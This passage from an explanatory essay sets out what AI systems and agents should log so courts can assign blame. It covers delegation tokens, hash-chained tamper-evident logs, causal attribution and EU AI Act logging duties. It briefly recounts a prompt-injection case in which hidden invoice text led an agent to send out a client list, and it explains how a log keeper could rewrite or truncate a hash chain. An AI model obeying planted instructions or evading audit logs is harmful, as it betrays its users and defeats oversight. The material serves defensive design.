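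That sentence is also poor evidence of what the user wanted, because it is only the model's interpretation of his words. It becomes much better evidence if he read it before approving the next step, because he then knew how the agent had understood him. To prove he read it, the prosecution needs a record that the sentence appeared on his screen, and many interfaces hide the reasoning until the user clicks.

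## What should AI systems record so that blame can be assigned fairly?

An AI system should record the user's requests, the warnings he got, the output he saw, kept and approved, and anything the operator added. Guilt often depends on these facts, and the usual chat log omits several of them. A fuller record can help an innocent user as much as a prosecutor, for example by showing that the user deleted an illegal picture within seconds. But it would also be a detailed file on millions of people who never commit a crime, so how long it is kept and who can open it matter a great deal.

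### Which facts does a court need?

A system has high *intent legibility* if its records let an outsider tell what a person asked for, was told, saw and approved. The table lists the questions a court has to answer and the data that would help answer them.

| Legal question | What to record | A dispute it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | Every prompt and upload, including edited and deleted ones, and anything the product remembered from earlier chats | Whether he specified the illegal element |
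| What did the system tell him? | The exact wording of each refusal and warning, and when it appeared | Whether he could reasonably believe that the woman in a picture had consented |
| What did he see? | Which outputs appeared on his screen, and for how long | Whether he knew what a file showed |
| What did he keep? | When he saved, copied, shared or deleted each output | Whether he possessed a picture, or adopted a threat that the model wrote |
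| What did he approve? | The action the agent proposed, the description he saw and his answer | Whether he knew about the illegal step |
| What did the operator add? | Dated versions of the system prompt and presets, any rewriting of the request, and who approved each change | Whether the company steered the model towards the illegal output |
| What produced the output? | Model and filter versions, settings, the random starting number and whatever the tools returned | Whether a counterfactual rerun used the right system |

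None of these entries records an intention, and a jury would still have to infer one.

Companies often keep the operator's part of the record badly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) imagines a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank wants to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use, and who had approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and emails. The paper proposes recording approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them in the same log as the technical data. Such a log would have been useful in the AlienChat case, where the defendants and the court disagree about why the defendants rewrote their system prompt, because a reason recorded at the time is usually better evidence than one given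 after an arrest.

### Whose instruction did the agent follow?

Agents need further records because they act in other people's systems and read other people's text. An agent often logs in to a website as its user, so the website's records attribute the agent's actions to the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens (digital passes) that name both the user who granted authority and the agent using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds that a website should be able to verify whether the agent has permission for a particular action.

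Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to £200 on train tickets. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes work to another agent, so the second agent might be allowed to spend only £80 on a single ticket. If the second agent tries to buy a gift card instead, the purchase fails and the attempt leaves a record. The user's lawyer can then use that record to show that the user never allowed the purchase.

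The record should also show who chose the limits. In some designs, a model infers the permissions from the user's words, so the limits may reflect the model's interpretation rather than the user's choice. The user's permission is also different from the permission that matters in hacking law, which must come from whoever controls the computer. If a user signs a token allowing the AI to enter a competitor's server, the token is evidence against that user.

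An agent should ask for confirmation before a risky step, such as making a payment, deleting data or using a password it has found. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the exact contents of the transaction. If the agent changes the payee after the user signs, the mandate no longer matches the transaction. The paper also discusses work by Lan and colleagues, who make each approval usable only once so that an agent cannot pay twice on one signature. A security tool could similarly tie an approval to using a specific password on a specific server.

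Finally, the log should record the source of every instruction. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software outside the agent's control should label each piece of text as it arrives, and that nobody should be able to change the label afterwards. In the earlier example of the accountant whose agent obeyed white text in an invoice, the log would show that the command to send out the client list came from the invoice file and not from him. The labels would help investigators but would not prevent the attack, because models are still influenced by text labelled as untrusted.

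*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that planted text may be gone after the incident, so the system should keep a copy of what the agent read. That copy would help the accountant prove his story and help a prosecutor refute a guilty user who blames a web page that has since changed. But a label shows which channel text came through, not who wrote it. A user could plant the instruction on a web page himself and send his agent there, and only evidence of who wrote the page would expose him.

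### How can a court tell if someone has edited the log?

A company under investigation could alter its log before handing it over. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the fingerprint $h_n$ of entry number $n$ depends on the content of the entry, $e_n$, and on the fingerprint of the entry before it:

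$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\, n,\, e_n)$$

$H$ is a function called SHA-256, and nobody has found two texts that it gives the same fingerprint. A toy version starts with a fingerprint of 0 and assigns each event a number. For each event, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the event's number and keeps the last two digits.

| Event | Event's number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| User submits a prompt | 52 | 52 |
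| Picture stays on screen for 4 seconds | 17 | 81 |
| User deletes the picture | 88 | 55 |

Suppose someone changes "4 seconds" to "40 minutes", which changes the event's number to 19. Anyone who recalculates the chain will get 83 instead of 81 for the second fingerprint, and 69 instead of 55 for the third.

A company that controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every later fingerprint too. It could also cut off the last line, which removes the evidence that the user deleted the picture and leaves a shorter chain with no errors. To guard against this, the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside it. *aiAuthZ* suggests a locked external store or a public register, and the user's own phone would also work. If the phone holds fingerprint 55, a log that ends at fingerprint 81 is incomplete.

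PeerReview, an older system for computer networks, used signed, tamper-evident logs in a similar way. According to *AUDITA* (2026), it guaranteed that a participant that had followed the rules could always defend itself against a false accusation, which is the protection an innocent defendant wants from a log.

A chain proves that nobody has altered the entries, but it cannot reveal an event, such as a warning, that the software never logged. Sardianos and colleagues would therefore place recorders at five points that an agent cannot avoid: when it calls the model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or hands over work. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 40 to 42 shows that an entry is missing.

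Before the system starts, they would also make the operator publish a signed statement of what it will record and for how long. A court could then tell missing evidence from evidence the operator never promised to collect. Their proposal is an untested architecture, and they accept that nobody has yet calibrated its alarms.

### What can an expert do with a good record?

Even a complete record may not show which of an agent's steps caused the harm. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on a simulated chain of four steps. The second step looks something up, and the fourth takes an action that follows the result 90% of the time. The first and third steps have no effect on the outcome.

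When the simulation reran the chain from the first step with fresh random draws, that useless step appeared to matter exactly as much as the lookup. This happens because the rerun also repeats the lookup, which may turn out differently. When the simulation kept the original draws for the later steps, the useless steps scored exactly zero. Mahale therefore wants systems to record the random draws, although, as noted earlier, reusing them favours answers close to the original.

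The lookup also scored zero in about one run in ten, because two of its effects cancelled out. An expert who treated a zero score as proof that a step did nothing would sometimes rule out the step that mattered most.

Mahale then compared two methods of identifying the responsible step. The first picks the last step that still affects the outcome, and the second picks the step with the largest effect under the original draws. They picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Both answers are defensible, because the first identifies when the outcome became inevitable and the second identifies which step influenced it most. If an agent sends a client's money to a fraudster, the first might pick the transfer and the second the web page that supplied the account number. A lawyer should ask the expert which method the analysis used. Mahale has not tested the methods on a working commercial agent,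 because none was available for the study.

Large groups of agents create another difficulty, which Sardianos and colleagues call "attribution laundering". If two interchangeable agents could each have sent a stolen file, removing either one changes nothing, and neither seems to be the cause. They propose an index that compares the effect of removing all the agents with the total effect of removing each one alone:

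$$\rho = \frac{v(\text{all}) - \sum_a v(a)}{v(\text{all})}$$

Here $v$ is the amount by which a removal lowers the probability of harm. With the two interchangeable agents, $\rho = (1-0)/1 = 1$, so the group caused the harm although neither agent was decisive. If the theft had needed both agents, the index would be $(1-2)/1 = -1$. A prosecutor could use this figure to answer a company that says none of its agents was necessary to the crime, but it would not help prove that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing.

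### What does the law already require?

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs, but only for "high-risk" systems and not before December 2027. These systems must be able to record events throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The provider must keep the logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must the deployer, roughly the business that uses the system, under Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*). Each must keep only the logs under its control, and data-protection law can override the six-month minimum. Someone who uses a system for private purposes is not a deployer and has no such duty.

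These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Mahale points out the oddity that Article 86 has given people a right to an explanation of certain decisions since August 2026, sixteen months before anyone has to keep the logs that could support an explanation.

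The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most chatbots fall outside Annex III because their makers do not offer them for use in these areas. The status of general-purpose chatbots is less certain because people can use them for almost anything, including sorting job applications. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that in such cases the user, not the supplier, sets the system's purpose.

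That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use that the *provider* intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. If the final guidelines keep that paragraph, some of the best-known chatbots could be classified as high-risk. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

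Even where Article 12 applies, it may not produce the evidence a criminal court needs. It is meant to help companies and regulators spot risks and monitor the system. It specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

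A draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was working, so that someone can check that it stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing whether a user had read a warning. The draft is more useful on retention, because it requires logs of irreversible harm to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither this standard nor its international counterpart was final, and CEN lists publication for May 2027.

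The Act does not require tamper-evident logs, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a draft internet standard for hash-chained agent records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) finds that the Act suggests a need for proof of which model version was running but does not define how to provide it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for much more, including records of the plans an agent rejected and a way for users to inspect what it did for them, but it is guidance, not law.

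The EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check whether they comply with the AI Act. It may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so police investigating a fraud would have to obtain the logs from the company.

American and British laws mostly require companies to keep records that already exist. Besides the US duty to keep reported CSAM for a year, the Stored Communications Act lets the government require certain online providers to preserve the records they hold for 90 days, and the government can renew the request once. The Act gives defendants no such power. In Britain, ministers can order telecommunications operators to keep data about who communicated, when and how for up to a year, but not the content of messages. Lawyers could dispute whether either law covers chatbot companies, and neither requires anyone to record a system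 prompt or a warning.

### Who else will read it?

Records kept for the courts may also be read for other purposes. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that at least hundreds of contractors have been reviewing prompts and pictures from users of Microsoft's Copilot, with people's faces visible. The contractors were judging how well the chatbot had edited the pictures, not looking for crimes. If companies had to keep more of this data, they would be tempted to use it for their own purposes, and people who knew this might stop asking about their health, sexuality or legal problems.

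The best reply is to store the legal record separately from the data that staff use. A company could encrypt the record, share the key with an independent custodian, open it only under a court order, and give the defence the same access as the prosecution. The company should also delete most of the record quickly, although this will sometimes destroy evidence before police seek it. In the North Carolina case mentioned earlier, about eight months passed between the tip and the police response, so a log kept only for the EU's six-month minimum would already have been deleted.

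A better rule is to delete records early by default and freeze the relevant record when somebody reports a problem. The user should be able to freeze a record too. If a chatbot produces an illegal picture that the user did not ask for, he could press a button that seals the log and deletes his copy of the picture. He would then have proof that he reacted promptly, without having to keep the picture or email it to anyone.

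None of these safeguards is adequate for people whose government punishes them just for asking a question. Requiring a court order is little protection if the courts grant one whenever the police ask, so the only safe option is to keep no log of such conversations.

Data-protection law in Europe and Britain raises a related objection, because it forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each entry and makes old contents permanently unreadable, while leaving the fingerprints in place. The fingerprints can still be checked, so a user who downloaded his own copy could prove years later that it matches. The system has to mix a random number into each fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could discover a one-word answer by testing the fingerprints of "yes" and "no". The user's copy has to include that number so that the match can be checked. If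 a defendant kept no copy, the chain still proves that he typed something at a particular time, but he can no longer prove that it was harmless.

### What if the output is illegal to keep?

A company cannot keep an archive of CSAM in case a court needs it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues describe a German rule that requires a provider to promptly remove or block an illegal picture once it learns of it. The provider may therefore have to delete the picture just when it becomes evidence.

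The company could keep the picture's digital fingerprint, the prompt, the random starting number and the model version instead of the picture itself. If the police find a file on a suspect's phone, they can link it to a log entry by comparing fingerprints, though a screenshot or cropped copy would not match exactly. An authorised laboratory could also recreate a lost picture from the other data.

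English law complicates that solution because its definition of an indecent pseudo-photograph includes stored data "capable of conversion" into one. A prosecutor could argue that a prompt and a starting number meet the definition. A court would probably reject the argument, since they are useless without the model, but a cautious company might delete them anyway. The safest arrangement, which works only for pictures that somebody has noticed, is for the company to give a sealed copy to the police or an official clearinghouse and then delete its own.

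### Alibis and careless clicks

People who know a system is recording them may write things to make themselves look innocent. A fraudster could begin every session by saying he is researching a novel, or end every instruction to an agent with "but only if it's legal". Such things are easy to say whether or not they are true, so a court should give more weight to what he did next. If he told the agent to obey the law and then approved its use of a stolen password, the approval is much better evidence of what he wanted than the instruction.

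Better logs cannot always reveal intent. A user might give an agent a vague order, add a sentence about staying within the law and leave the agent to work for a month. Even if he hoped for a crime, the log would support his defence, however detailed it was, and the prosecution would need other evidence. Operators can hide their intent in the same way by recording a respectable reason for every change to a system prompt.

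Approvals are unreliable because people click on them without thinking. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisation chart does not prove human oversight. It says they need a named reviewer with the authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Ojewale and colleagues say that when software drafts doctors' notes, investigators would want to know how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged.

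A record of how long the user took to approve each step can help assign blame. If a user approved 300 steps in a day, 290 of them in under two seconds each, he was probably not reading them. His lawyer could use those figures to argue that he did not know about the illegal step. For an offence that requires only recklessness, the prosecutor could use the same figures to argue that he knew the agent needed watching and had stopped watching it.

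Designers can make each approval better evidence of intent by having the agent ask for fewer of them. The agent could ask only before serious steps, describe each step in plain words, and require the user to type something specific, such as the name of the organisation whose computer the agent is about to enter. The log should keep both the description and the action, in case the agent described the action wrongly. Even a slow, careful click does not prove that the user understood the request. Someone with no technical training might study a request to "escalate privileges on the host" for a full minute without realising that it meant breaking in.

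### When the company keeps the log, or nobody does

The operator or developer may also be a suspect, and it usually controls the evidence. Keeping copies of the fingerprints outside the organisation stops it from rewriting the log later, but not from making a false entry to begin with. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder from inside a single organisation. Other people's records can only expose inconsistencies with the false entry. Websites, payment companies and users' own devices should therefore keep separate records of what an agent did.

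Defendants often cannot inspect the private systems that produce the evidence against them. A fair rule would give the defence everything the company gives the police, as well as the system prompt and a chance for a defence expert to rerun the model. If the company is the defendant and cannot produce a record it had promised to keep, the judge could let the jury draw conclusions from its absence. If the defendant is a user, the missing record is not his fault and should count as a reason for doubt.

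A model running on someone's own computer has no provider log. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that a developer who releases a model for download cannot store what its users request. A law could require such models to keep a log on the user's machine, but anyone who can modify the software can remove that feature, and the people with the most to hide would be the first to do so.

Investigators then have to rely on what is on the computer, such as saved prompts, added components and the data that some programs write into each image file. These can be excellent evidence against a careless offender, although he could have deleted or forged them. The man in the earlier example, whose home model produced an illegal picture he had not asked for, would find it harder to rely on such records. If he deleted the picture after four seconds, only his own machine recorded the deletion, and a prosecutor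 can say that he changed the clock. He could have protected himself by regularly sending fingerprints of his log to an outside service, but hardly anyone would think to do that before something went wrong.
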